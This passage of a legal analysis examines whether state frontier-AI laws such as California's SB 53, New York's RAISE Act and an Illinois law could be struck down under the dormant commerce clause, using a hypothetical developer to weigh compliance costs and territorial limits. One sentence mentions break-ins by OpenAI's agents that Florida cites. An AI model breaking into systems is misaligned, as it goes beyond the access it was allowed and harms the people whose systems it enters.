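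The producers conceded that the law treated California farmers the same as out-of-state farmers. A trial judge had dismissed the case before anyone presented evidence, so the justices only had to decide whether the producers' allegations, if true, would show a violation. All nine rejected a separate theory about the law's effects on conduct in other states. They divided over Pike balancing, and different justices joined different parts of Gorsuch's opinion.

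Thomas, Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan and Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of Gorsuch's opinion that said the case was far from a typical Pike case. The five justices said courts typically use Pike to uncover hidden discrimination, and that some related cases protect trucks, trains and other means of interstate transport. They also agreed on the closing part, which urged caution in striking down state laws.

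Only Thomas and Barrett joined the part in which Gorsuch argued that judges cannot weigh farmers' costs against a law's moral and health benefits. He likened the task, as Scalia had, to deciding "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy." The same three justices refused to count noneconomic harms in other states, such as harm to the pigs there. Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan found that the producers had not alleged a substantial burden, but Barrett disagreed.

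Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Samuel Alito, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden. They would have sent the case back for the lower court to consider whether the burden clearly exceeded the law's benefits.

| Justices | Could courts weigh the costs against the benefits? | Had the producers alleged a substantial burden? |
|---|---|---|
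| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No |
| Barrett | No | Yes |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes |

Six justices therefore kept Pike balancing for cases like this one, and five thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden. The producers needed five justices to agree with them on both points, but only four did, so they lost 5–4.

The four justices who found no substantial burden relied on *Exxon*. They reasoned that farmers could give all their pigs more room, set aside some pigs for California or stop selling there. If some left the market, others could take their place, and several smaller farms had told the Court they welcomed the chance. Producers could pass at least some of the cost on to Californians, who had voted for the law.

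Roberts replied that the producers had alleged more than the cost of compliance. Different cuts from one pig go to buyers all over the country, so a farmer in Indiana might have to follow California's rule even if he didn't want to sell there. Roberts compared the case to a 1959 case about an Illinois law requiring a particular kind of mudguard on trucks. The mudguards cost only about $30 a vehicle, but changing them on the way into Illinois could take two to four hours and be very dangerous. The Court considered the delay and danger as well as the price, and struck the law down.

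When no single line of reasoning has a majority, lower courts normally follow the narrowest one that supported the result. Mezzina explained on the a16z panel that the *Exxon* reasoning may therefore bind them, even though five justices disagreed with it. Kavanaugh thought it did bind them. He also thought that a better-drafted complaint against Proposition 12 or a similar law could still succeed.

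### Opponents and defenders of the AI laws

Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups, was among the tech groups that opposed the RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Perault and Ramaswamy published their argument in September 2025, before New York's governor signed the act and the legislature rewrote it. They also criticized Colorado's 2024 law and a California bill on automated decisions, but not SB 53.

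They argue that AI developers lack the choices that saved the pork law. A developer can't reliably keep its model out of one state, especially if anyone can download it, and can't write a safety document about New York alone. Many people use AI tools for free, so developers can't raise the price for them. Startups would suffer most because they have few lawyers, and time spent assessing catastrophes might take away from work on more ordinary safety problems. The authors see little benefit to weigh against these burdens, because a malicious developer could complete the paperwork and then ignore it.

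Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more guarded, even though the law firm wrote it for the American Innovators Network, an advocacy group for technology startups that presumably wanted a stronger memo. It advises that challengers will have to show more than compliance costs. It says the best targets are laws that a company cannot escape by leaving the state or separating its production, laws whose cost it cannot pass on to customers, and laws that fall more heavily on consumers outside the state. The firm considers a Pike claim relatively unlikely to succeed if a company can offer a different version in each state.

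Both documents overstate one point in the states' favor. The memo attributes the *Exxon* reasoning to the Court, and Perault and Ramaswamy attribute it to a majority, but only four justices joined that part of the opinion.

Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, calls the Andreessen Horowitz argument "legally dubious and unlikely to succeed in court." He writes for the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank that studies how law can deal with the risks of advanced AI and so has an interest in seeing laws on those risks survive. He points out that the Court in *Pike* set safety laws apart, and that whether the RAISE Act makes anyone safer is a policy judgment for New York's legislature. A judge is unlikely to overrule it. Bullock is less convincing when he faults opponents for citing the dissents in the pork case, because Sotomayor and Kagan agreed with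 Roberts's group that *Pike* balancing survives, which gave that view a majority.

The startup argument is also much weaker against the laws as enacted, because few startups will cross the computing threshold and most of the duties fall on large developers. Smaller frontier developers still have some duties. For example, according to Clifford Chance's *SB 53 California sets standards for AI transparency* (2025), every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, whatever its revenue. But a company with half a billion dollars in revenue has paying customers, so it can raise prices even if most of its users pay nothing.

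Larkfield's best argument from the memo's list is that it cannot separate its production by state, because it has one model and one safety framework. It also can't escape SB 53 by leaving the California market, because its headquarters are there. Roberts's reasoning would help too, since a change made for one state reaches users everywhere. But neither point matters unless the burden is substantial.

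### What compliance costs

Little public evidence exists on the cost of these laws, and the most specific figures are estimates by language models. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several leading models to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart, a critic of the bill at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, took the wide range as a sign of how unpredictable the law would be.

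Even the highest estimate is small for a company like Larkfield. At $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000. If Larkfield had outside lawyers do everything at $1,000 an hour, it would pay at most $2.81 million, or about 0.14 percent of its $2 billion in revenue. The pork producers lost even though they alleged a 9.2 percent increase in production costs.

A court would not give these figures much weight. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* calls compliance cost estimates in general "notoriously unreliable," and the language models estimated costs for the June 2025 version of the bill, which still included outside audits, five years of record-keeping and the ban on risky releases. But estimates based on hours of paperwork would leave out the cost of a delayed release, and the ban might have caused long delays. The enacted law mainly requires a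 large developer to have its documents ready and its ownership statement on file.

A court should also count only the costs that the law adds. According to Bullock, SB 53 requires the kind of safety protocols that every frontier developer already writes and publishes. If Larkfield spends $3 million a year on its framework and would spend $2.8 million without the law, the burden is $200,000 a year. Even on the panel that a16z hosted, the appellate lawyer William Jay said that filing disclosures before releasing a model "may not seem like a very large burden." He worried more about the precedent of needing one state's permission to do business in other states.

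Illinois's audit is a better target. It imposes an expense that many developers, most of them based outside Illinois, might not choose, and it requires them to give an outsider access to confidential material. In the pork case, Barrett refused to weigh dollars against a moral objection to cruelty, but Illinois's law aims to prevent deaths and property damage, which courts routinely compare with money. If she agreed to weigh them, she would be the fifth vote for balancing among the justices who accepted the pork producers' claim of a substantial burden. A challenger would still have to show that the audit is a substantial burden, and nobody has published what one costs.

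### Weighing catastrophes that have not happened

Courts have struck down state safety laws before. Iowa banned 65-foot double-trailer trucks that most neighboring states allowed, so trucking companies had to drive around the state or switch to smaller trucks. The longer trucks had been on the road for years, so accident data was available. Both sides presented safety evidence at a 14-day trial, and the judge found the longer trucks as safe as the ones Iowa permitted. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1981.

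Nobody can count the catastrophes that SB 53 prevents. Suppose the law costs five large developers a total of $15 million a year, or $3 million each. If a catastrophe would cause $1 billion in damage, the law must lower the annual chance of one by at least 1.5 percentage points to justify its cost. If the damage would be $100 billion, a reduction of 0.015 points is enough, or about one chance in 6,700. Pike balancing also concerns local benefits, so if only an eighth of the damage would occur in California, the required reductions rise to 12 points and 0.12 points. A reduction of 0.12 points is easy to believe, unlike one of 12 points, but no trial could establish either.

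This uncertainty favors the state, because the challenger has to show that the burden is clearly excessive. Perault and Ramaswamy object that a judge might accept a legislature's claims about safety without any evidence. California has some evidence, though it is general. SB 53 grew out of a June 2025 report by a state working group. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the report as drawing on empirical research, historical case studies and modeling. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from Rinehart's own think tank, AEI, also supports the approach, calling mandated transparency "the right starting point" for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents that Florida cites would help a state show that the danger is more than speculation, although none is known to have come near the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

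Developers have evidence of what compliance costs them but have not produced it. A developer that did would have to open its compliance budget to the state's lawyers, who would ask how much of the work it was already doing. It would also have to argue publicly that safety documents aren't worth the money. In December 2025 Bullock knew of no company that had challenged the best-known state AI laws. xAI has since sued over two AI laws, but mostly on grounds other than compliance costs. Its case against California's law on disclosing training data rests on free speech and trade secrets, according to Sokhansanj's *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026). Its case against Colorado included a commerce clause claim, but Baker Botts' *xAI sues to enjoin Colorado's AI Act before June 30 effective date* describes that claim as an objection to the law's reach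 outside the state. The Justice Department's task force could bring a Pike claim without any developer, but it would still need developers' figures to prove the burden.

### The combined burden of many states' laws

States proposed more than 1,000 AI laws in their 2025 sessions, by Perault and Ramaswamy's count, and Levy reported that they were still passing new ones in mid-2026. Developers might reasonably complain that the laws are tolerable individually but not together. However, most of these laws have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and a judge considering SB 53 would have no reason to count the cost of a law on chatbots for children against it.

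Courts have considered other states' laws when the rules clashed. The mudguards that Illinois required in the 1959 case were illegal in Arkansas, so no truck could legally drive through both states without changing them. In 1945 the Supreme Court struck down Arizona's limit on train length, partly because other states could set different limits and trains would have to stop at the borders to add or remove cars. Both cases involved transport, which the justices in the pork case treated as special. Larkfield could compare its model to a railroad, since other businesses rely on it, but filing an incident report does not stop messages from crossing state lines. The three frontier laws also don't contradict each other.

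Adding up compatible laws is harder to justify. If 20 states adopt SB 53 and the total burden becomes excessive, a court would have to decide which law is invalid. Striking down only the twentieth would permanently favor the states that acted first, while striking down all 20 would make California's law unconstitutional because of what other legislatures did later. Gorsuch raised a similar problem in the pork case. Kavanaugh had emphasized that the California market is too valuable for many producers to leave, and Gorsuch replied that striking down the law for that reason would give voters in small states more power over their own markets than voters in large ones.

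The total also depends on what each new law requires. Suppose Larkfield spends $1 million on a safety framework and $50,000 on filing it in each additional state. Complying in all 50 states would cost $3.45 million, or 0.17 percent of its revenue. If each state instead required its own $2 million audit of the same model, the total would be $100 million, or 5 percent of revenue.

In the second case, Larkfield would have a better argument than the total cost of compliance. Under *Pike*, a court considers whether a state could protect its residents as well with less effect on interstate trade, and a state could do so by accepting an equivalent audit from another state. None of the three frontier laws accepts compliance with another state's law. This lack of recognition costs Larkfield nothing while only Illinois requires an audit. If New York also required one, each state would have to explain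 why the other's audit was not good enough, and Larkfield could raise that question in court without having to put a dollar value on a catastrophe.

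## When a state law regulates conduct outside its borders

A developer can also object that a state has no authority over the conduct at all, even if complying with the law costs almost nothing. Suppose New York required Larkfield to send it a one-line email before every training run in Texas. No judge would call that a substantial burden on commerce, but Larkfield could still dispute New York's authority over a Texas data center. Courts long read the dormant commerce clause as limiting a state's power to regulate conduct outside its borders, but since the 2023 pork case it has been unclear how much of that limit remains.

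### A takeover, a liquor price and a beer price

The modern doctrine began with *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), a case about an attempted takeover. MITE, a company based in Connecticut, offered to buy the shares of Chicago Rivet & Machine from the public. Illinois required buyers to register such offers with the state, which could block the ones it thought unfair. Illinois residents held 27 percent of the shares, so the law mostly governed sales by shareholders in other states to a buyer in Connecticut. The Supreme Court struck down the law, with five justices relying on Pike balancing. Four also wrote that a state may not directly regulate transactions wholly outside its borders, but that part of the opinion lacked a majority.

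Two cases about alcohol gave the idea majority support. New York made distillers post their prices each month and promise that they charged no less anywhere else in the US. If a distiller posted $10 a bottle for March, it couldn't drop the price to $9 in New Jersey that month without breaking its promise to New York. The Court struck the law down in *Brown-Forman v. New York State Liquor Authority* (1986). Connecticut's milder law made out-of-state brewers promise that their prices were no higher than in the neighboring states. The Court struck that down too, in *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989).

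The *Healy* opinion stated, in terms not limited to beer, that a state may not apply its law to commerce wholly outside its borders, even if that commerce affects people inside the state. Read literally, this would stop New York from regulating almost anything Larkfield does in Texas or California, however dangerous for New Yorkers. It would also invalidate many ordinary laws on product safety and labeling. In *Bounded Extraterritoriality*, Mason and Knoll (2024) quote the law professor Katherine Florey's conclusion that such statements "cannot mean what they appear to say."

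### What the pork case rejected and what it left

Reading the *Healy* opinion literally, the pork producers argued for an "almost per se" rule, under which a state law would be almost automatically invalid if its practical effect was to control commerce in other states. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule. Writing for the majority, Justice Gorsuch explained that the alcohol cases and a 1935 case about milk prices were about protectionism. In each, a state had tied local prices to prices elsewhere and so deprived outsiders of a competitive advantage. He added that many state laws, and maybe most, influence behavior in other states. For example, income taxes lead people to move, and environmental rules affect where companies build factories.

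The majority left three things in place. It did not overrule the decisions against laws that tie prices in one state to prices in another. It accepted that courts must sometimes decide where one state's authority ends, and noted that they have used the Due Process and Full Faith and Credit Clauses to do so. It also distinguished *Edgar* in a footnote, now the main hope of companies fighting state AI laws. According to the footnote, the Illinois takeover law directly regulated out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to Illinois, whereas California's pork law covered only meat that companies chose to sell in California. Gorsuch noted a suggestion that *Edgar* was really about the "horizontal separation of powers," meaning the division of authority among the states.

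The footnote did not decide whether a law like the one in *Edgar* is unconstitutional today, or which clause would make it so. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Territoriality Principle Without a Clause*, a comment posted on the day of the decision, criticizes it for leaving both questions open. It borrows the law professor Donald Regan's example that Michigan could ban bringing cigarettes into the state, but surely not making them in North Carolina. Almost everyone shares that intuition, yet no clause in the Constitution states it, and courts deciding private lawsuits often apply their own state's law to events elsewhere. Justice Kavanaugh, writing only for himself, suggested that some other clauses might limit laws like California's. The Federalist Society lists these as the import-export, privileges and immunities, and full faith and credit clauses.

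Denning (2023) concludes that extraterritoriality is no longer part of dormant commerce clause doctrine. That is a fair reading of *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, but some lower courts have not adopted it.

### Art sales, generic drugs and e-cigarette liquid

California once required sellers to pay the artist a 5 percent royalty when they resold a work of art, if the sale took place in California or the seller lived there. A Californian who sold a $1 million painting in New York owed the artist $50,000, even if the painting, the artist and the buyer had never been to California. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), an enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the state could not regulate a sale in another state just because the seller lived in California. The court struck down that part of the law and left the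 rest for other judges to consider.

The decision relied on the broad language of *Healy*, so the pork case has weakened it. The drug-price cases are a better test of what survives, because one of them was decided after the pork case. Maryland banned "unconscionable" price increases on generic drugs sold in the state. Manufacturers mostly sell these drugs to national wholesalers, so the law reached sales between companies outside Maryland. The Fourth Circuit struck down the law in 2018.

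Minnesota passed a similar law, which made manufacturers liable for raising a generic drug's price by more than a set amount if the drug reached a Minnesota consumer. Neither the manufacturers behind the lawsuit nor the three largest wholesalers were Minnesota companies. The state conceded that it would penalize a Colorado manufacturer for charging a New Jersey distributor too much if the drugs later ended up in Minnesota. The Eighth Circuit upheld an order blocking the law in *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025). It held that the pork case had preserved the rule against controlling prices in other states, and that the rule applies even to a law that doesn't favor local companies.

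The last step is open to doubt, because Gorsuch had explained the price cases as cases about discrimination, and Minnesota was trying to help its patients rather than its drug makers. But the Eighth Circuit declined to rehear the case in August 2025, and the trial court entered final judgment that November with the parties' agreement. In its *Plaintiff's Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025), the manufacturers' trade group also cited the ruling to a federal judge in Chicago as a reason to block a comparable Illinois law.

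The manufacturers were connected to Minnesota through their licenses there, but they won because the particular sales took place elsewhere. Larkfield could use that distinction, since having customers in New York doesn't make everything it does in San Francisco a New York transaction. It would still have to overcome the judges' emphasis on prices, because a duty to publish a safety framework doesn't set prices. The drug ruling would apply almost directly if Minnesota capped what Larkfield could charge a reseller in Virginia because Minnesotans eventually used the model.

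An older decision, *Legato Vapors v. Cook* (2017), may be more useful to developers. Indiana regulated e-cigarette liquid partly by regulating the factories that made it, including their sinks and their contracts with security firms. The Seventh Circuit held that Indiana could set standards for liquid sold in the state but could not control how factories in other states operated. The same court hears federal appeals from Illinois, so challengers to Illinois's frontier law would probably cite this case first. Its status is uncertain because the judges relied on *Healy*, which the Supreme Court has since narrowed. Still, Indiana's law was closer to the one in *Edgar* than California's pork law was, since it directed how people in other states had to work.

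### xAI's challenge to Colorado

On April 9, 2026, xAI became the first frontier developer to use these arguments against a major state AI law. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges Colorado's 2024 law on the use of AI in important decisions about people. Most of the complaint concerns free speech, but one count alleges that Colorado is regulating conduct outside the state. That count relies on the commerce clause and the horizontal separation of powers, and cites due process, the Tenth Amendment and the equal sovereignty of the states in support.

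The law protected "consumers," which it defined as Colorado residents, without requiring them to be in Colorado. xAI gives the example of a health care company that has no office in Colorado and buys access to xAI's model, Grok. If the company used Grok in a medical decision about a Coloradan visiting one of the company's offices in another state, xAI could be liable, even though it had built Grok in California and nothing in the example had happened in Colorado. Each violation could cost $20,000. xAI also claims it would have to change its products nationwide to comply, although it is less definite about whether it would have to retrain Grok.

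xAI has some support for this argument. In 2022 the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law on precious-metal dealers because it covered a sale to a Minnesota resident anywhere in the world. But that decision does not bind judges in Colorado, where the more relevant precedent is a 2015 opinion by Gorsuch himself, then an appeals judge. He upheld the state's renewable energy rules and, as Mason and Knoll recount, called extraterritoriality the "most dormant" part of the doctrine.

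xAI also overstates the footnote in the pork case. Its complaint cites the footnote as establishing that laws directly regulating out-of-state transactions are unconstitutional, but Gorsuch only explained how such a law differed from California's. He was also describing people with no connection to the regulating state, while xAI acknowledges that it does business in Colorado and has many registered users there. The traveling patient illustrates the law's reach but is a weak reason to strike down the whole law, because a judge could exclude decisions made elsewhere and leave Colorado free to regulate a Denver bank's use of Grok, much as the Ninth Circuit removed only the out-of-state sales from California's art law.

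The case stalled before any judge ruled on this. The Justice Department moved to join xAI's side on April 24. Although the president's order on state AI laws had complained of states regulating beyond their borders, the department concentrated on equal protection, according to LawFuel, arguing that the law's allowance for diversity efforts was unlawful. Three days later, with the agreement of all three parties, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), Colorado may not punish violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction or in the 14 days afterward.

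Colorado's legislature then replaced the law, and the governor signed the new one on May 14. According to the National Law Review, the court's order gives xAI 28 days after the state adopts final rules to seek an injunction, and allows it to amend its complaint to challenge the new law. To revive the territorial claim, xAI would have to show that the new law also reaches decisions made outside Colorado.

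xAI's suit over California's training-data law was already before the Ninth Circuit by then, after a trial judge refused to block the law, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports. A territorial argument would be awkward there for a company with its headquarters in Palo Alto. Such an argument would have better prospects in xAI's suit over Minnesota's law on AI-generated images, because the Eighth Circuit's rulings bind federal trial judges there.

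### How strict a limit scholars want

In a brief in the pork case, the law professor Lea Brilmayer (2022) urged the Supreme Court to keep a narrow rule that bars a state from directly regulating commercial conduct in another state. Brilmayer argued that California may not do this, whatever it may do about imported pork. The rule would leave most market rules alone.

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas wants a much stricter limit on state regulation of AI. In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), he told a House subcommittee that developing frontier models is a national matter, while states may regulate how people use them locally. He says the pork case is different because "a pig is a pig," whereas a model trained to satisfy one state differs from a model trained to satisfy another. A developer can't afford fifty training runs, so one state's training rule determines which model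 everyone gets.

That difference is real, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Frazier draws. It applies to rules that change training, but the three frontier laws mostly require documents and reports. Developers can also change much of a model's behavior after training. Frazier's claim that the danger of AI-assisted bioweapons makes regulation exclusively federal is even harder to accept. He lists contagions among the crises that belong to the national government, but quarantine was one of Chief Justice Marshall's examples of state power.

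Frazier also cites a remark by the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who hoped it would protect people in the "city, state, country, and world." In The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, he treats such remarks as admissions that states are trying to regulate beyond their borders. But a legislature can aim to help people elsewhere with a law that regulates only conduct within the state. Many Californians voted for the pork law because they cared about pigs in other states, and the Court upheld it. Frazier concedes in the same essay that scholars and judges haven't agreed on which part of the Constitution the territorial limit comes from.

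Frazier's later proposal, *The Obstruction Doctrine* (2026), tries to avoid that problem. It starts from a 1925 case in which Washington State refused a man permission to run a bus between Seattle and Portland because it thought the route already had enough transport. The Supreme Court ruled for him. From this and later cases, Frazier derives a rule against state laws that close off national markets, fragment a subject that needs national uniformity, or hinder established federal projects. He argues that the pork case left these principles intact because the Court questioned only whether judges can weigh moral benefits against economic costs.

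The bus case doesn't help much with disclosure laws, because Washington State had kept a competitor out, while New York will let any developer operate if it files its documents. The uniformity argument has a larger problem, since the majority in the pork case said the Court has "only rarely" used the commerce clause to close a whole field to the states, and then only when differing rules would impede the flow of goods. Differing report deadlines do not stop anyone from using a model across state lines. The Court could infer a national interest in open highways from decades of federal spending on them, but federal policy on state AI laws so far consists mainly of an executive order and unpassed bills.

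The proposal also has little to do with territory. Frazier objects to hundreds of counties banning data centers within their own borders. In his earlier testimony, he argued that a state's authority ends at its border, but under the obstruction doctrine a state can lack authority even over a building inside its border because the country needs it. A judge might accept one theory and reject the other, and Texas, which hosts Larkfield's training, would have reason to favor only the first.

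Mason and Knoll offer a more precise test that separates three questions courts tend to confuse: whether the state is regulating people it has no authority over, whether it is regulating so broadly that it takes over matters that belong to other states, and whether it is burdening trade too much. They also explain why a limit matters even to people who like California's policies. California's fire-safety rules once led manufacturers to put flame retardants in products throughout the country. The chemicals turned out to be harmful, and people nationwide lived with the mistake for years.

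For the second question, Mason and Knoll borrow a test from tax law. Suppose every state taxed its residents on all their income and outsiders on income earned in the state, with no credit for tax paid elsewhere. Someone who lived in one state and worked in another would pay tax twice on the same income, while someone who worked in their home state would pay once. The Court therefore asks what would happen if every state had the same tax. Mason and Knoll would ask whether more than one state would inevitably regulate the same activity if every state used the same basis for regulating. If so, a judge could presume that the law goes too far.

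A rule about sales inside a state passes this test because each sale happens in one place. New York's territorial scope clause would probably fail because, if every state copied it, fifty states would regulate Larkfield's single safety framework. A rule covering only developers headquartered in the state would pass. Under a strict version of the test, California would therefore be free to regulate Larkfield's framework, while New York and Illinois might not be. Most opponents of California's influence would not want that result. No court has adopted the test for regulation, and little in the pork opinion encourages judges to adopt it.

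### Training, frameworks, reports and release

Whether a state law reaches too far beyond the state's borders depends on the duty it imposes and the legal theory applied. The table estimates how well each state could defend the main kinds of duty against a territorial challenge by Larkfield. It leaves out free speech and the cost of compliance.

| Duty | Where the conduct takes place | California | New York and Illinois |
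|---|---|---|---|
| Follow rules on how to train (no frontier law has them) | Decisions in San Francisco, computers in Texas | Good, with some doubt about the Texas part | Poor as a direct order, better as a condition of local sale |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | San Francisco | Very good | Good for models offered in the state |
| Report incidents | Filing in San Francisco, accident anywhere | Very good | Good for models offered in the state, poor for others |
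| Hire an outside auditor (Illinois only) | Mostly San Francisco | Not required | Fair |
| Meet conditions before release | Wherever people can use the model | Very good | Very good for local release, poor for release elsewhere |

New York might order Larkfield not to train a large model without certain safeguards, or it might forbid Larkfield to offer New Yorkers a model trained without them. The first order would resemble Michigan's ban on making cigarettes in North Carolina, and the second would resemble the pork law. Larkfield would probably respond to either by using the safeguards for its one national model. The difference matters legally because only the second order lets Larkfield avoid the safeguards by staying out of New York. Frazier thinks that option is too costly to be a real choice, but staying out of the regulated market was also too costly for many pork producers.

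**Safety frameworks.** A duty to publish information about a product is an ordinary condition of selling it. New York and Illinois go further by fining a large developer that doesn't follow its published framework. If Larkfield skips a promised test in San Francisco, New York can fine it for conduct that took place entirely in California. New York's best reply is that Larkfield wrote the promise itself and made it to New Yorkers among others. Holding a seller to its own statements is much less intrusive than dictating where the sinks go in its facilities.

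Illinois's audit is closer to the Indiana case. It requires Larkfield to hire an outside firm and open its California records to that firm. But Illinois lets Larkfield choose the auditor and most of the standard for the audit, while Indiana specified even the qualifications of the security firms' staff. Illinois can also use the audit to check whether a company selling there is doing what it promised, so a judge could treat it as inspection of a seller rather than management of an out-of-state office.

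A state has a local reason to want reports of AI incidents that happen elsewhere. An accident in Texas can reveal a defect in a model that people also use in Chicago, just as a brake failure in one state can reveal a defect in the same car sold in another. The state does not have this reason if the model was never available there.

Illinois's law is vulnerable to an extraterritoriality challenge because it has no clause limiting its incident rules by territory. Suppose Larkfield builds a new model that only its engineers in San Francisco use. They lose control of it, and it injures a technician in Texas. New York's clause excludes the model as long as nobody develops, deploys or operates it in New York. Read literally, Illinois's law requires a report and could support a fine, even though Larkfield's only connection with Illinois is selling an older model there.

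A court would probably avoid the constitutional question by reading the law narrowly. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Avery v. State Farm* (2005) that an Illinois statute does not apply outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to. Larkfield could use that presumption to argue that the law covers only models with some link to Illinois. The legislature could settle the matter, and would lose very little, by copying New York's clause.

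A state has its strongest case when it sets conditions for making a model available to people within its borders. New York's abandoned ban on risky releases would have been easier to defend on this point than some of the milder duties that replaced it, because releasing a model in New York is conduct within the state. The ban would have been vulnerable only if New York had applied it to a release in Ohio. A model that anyone can download is a harder case, because a developer cannot publish the weights in Ohio without also making them available in New York.

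### Home states, market states and moving away

California regulates Larkfield mainly as its home state. The managers who write the framework, run the tests and decide on release work in San Francisco, and a state needs no special justification to regulate conduct on its own territory. The results affect other states, but that alone has not been a constitutional objection since the pork case. New York and Illinois regulate Larkfield as market states. Their authority comes from Larkfield's decision to sell there, and is strongest over what people in those states receive and weakest over what Larkfield does with models those people can't use.

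If the art case is still good law, California cannot regulate everything its own residents do elsewhere. If California prohibited certain training methods, Larkfield could argue that the training happens in Texas. California would answer that it is regulating the decision to train, which Larkfield's managers make in San Francisco. That answer might not succeed, because a seller could also have decided in California to sell a painting in New York. Texas would not have this problem, since it could regulate the data center directly.

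Suppose Larkfield moved its headquarters and all its staff to Austin. California would become another market state, with the same claim to regulate as New York. SB 53 would still apply on its face, and California could defend it as a condition of selling to Californians. But the state could no longer justify the law by pointing to Larkfield's management in California, so the law's duties on internal use would be much easier to challenge. California's courts would also lose general jurisdiction over Larkfield, and its officials would have fewer of the company's assets within reach.

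Moving only the data center would change almost nothing under the three frontier laws. If Larkfield trained in Nevada instead of Texas, its framework and reports would still come from San Francisco, and its customers would still be in New York and Chicago. Reincorporating in another state would not help either, because none of the laws depends on where a developer is incorporated.

To escape all three laws with any confidence, Larkfield would have to leave California and stop offering its models in all three states. If Larkfield earned its $2 billion in the United States, and 40 percent of it in those states, in line with the Illinois lawmakers' estimate of their market share, it would give up $800 million a year to avoid compliance costs of perhaps a few million. Relocation is a believable threat only if a state adopts a law far more expensive than the current ones, or if courts accept a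 territorial theory that makes companies answerable mainly to their home state, not to the states where they sell. Under that theory, moving to a lenient state would be worth much more because the company could keep selling everywhere.

### Climate lawsuits and state tort law

States also influence distant conduct by awarding damages. In *Suncor v. Boulder County*, the city of Boulder and Boulder County are suing Suncor and ExxonMobil for a share of the local costs of climate change. Colorado's supreme court let the case proceed in 2025, and the US Supreme Court agreed to review that decision. The oil companies argue that federal law bars state tort claims over emissions from around the world. In 2021, the federal appeals court that covers New York accepted a similar argument and rejected New York City's suit against five oil companies.

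The effect on frontier developers depends on the reason the Supreme Court gives. If it ruled for the oil companies because of the Clean Air Act, Larkfield would gain little, since no comparable statute covers AI. Larkfield would gain much more if the Court ruled that the Constitution itself forbids a state to use tort law against conduct mostly outside its borders. Larkfield could then argue that Illinois tort law can't govern how it trained a model in Texas or tested it in San Francisco. The Court could also decide that it has to wait, because no Colorado court has tried the case yet.

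Even a broad ruling might not defeat the Illinois victim's claim. Boulder's harm comes from many decades of emissions by countless people and companies, and only a tiny part of those emissions came from Colorado. The Illinois victim was injured in Illinois by one attacker who had used one company's model. Courts were applying the law of the place of injury to cases like that long before the idea of a horizontal separation of powers appeared. Florida's request to halt OpenAI's development would be much more vulnerable to such a ruling, because it would use one state's law to control future conduct everywhere rather than to compensate a person hurt at home.

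## Whether a service can differ by state: online gambling

A state law is much easier to defend if a company can follow it for people in that state and ignore it everywhere else. In the early years of the web, judges doubted that online businesses could do this. In 1996 New York made it a crime to send minors sexual material over the internet if it was harmful to them. Library groups were among those who challenged the law, and in 1997 a federal judge, Preska, blocked it under the dormant commerce clause in *American Libraries Ass'n v. Pataki*. Preska noted that libraries put their catalogues, event listings and some texts and art online, where people in any state could see them.

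Preska gave three reasons. First, a website owner in Oregon could not keep New Yorkers out, so New York was in effect regulating what Oregonians showed each other. Second, the law placed a large burden on the whole internet but brought little benefit to New York's children, because the state could do little about material from abroad. Third, the internet, like the railroads, needed consistent rules. The first reason relies on the extraterritoriality doctrine that the pork case has since narrowed. All three are much weaker if a website can tell where its users are. New York did not appeal, according to Media Coalition, and other courts followed the ruling for years.

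### Washington's ban on online poker

States disagree about gambling more sharply than about most online businesses. Washington State made internet gambling a felony in 2006, but its licensed card rooms could still offer poker. Lee Rousso, a lawyer and poker player, argued that the ban protected those card rooms from outside competition and that the state could have licensed online poker instead.

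Washington's supreme court unanimously upheld the ban in *Rousso v. State* (2010). The law treated online gambling businesses alike wherever they were based, and the state had good reasons to worry about addiction, underage players and organized crime. The court thought the burden on interstate commerce was modest because a gambling site could easily exclude Washingtonians, for example by refusing to register anyone who gave a Washington address. Within weeks PokerStars, then the largest poker site, stopped offering real-money games in the state.

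The court did not require a site to have a way of complying while it stayed in Washington. Being able to leave was enough.

### Federal gambling laws that depend on state borders

Congress had already restricted gambling across state lines. The Wire Act of 1961, aimed at bookmakers who used the telephone, forbids betting businesses to transmit sports bets from one state to another. If both states allow sports betting, a business may send information between them that helps people place bets, but it still may not transmit the bets. The Justice Department decided in 2011 that the act covers only sports and reversed that position in 2018, but a federal appeals court rejected the reversal in 2021.

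Under the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006, a gambling business commits a federal crime if it knowingly accepts a credit card payment, or most other kinds of payment, for an unlawful online bet. Which bets are unlawful depends mostly on other laws, including the law of the state where the player makes the bet. A poker site licensed in one state can therefore break federal law by taking money from a player in Washington.

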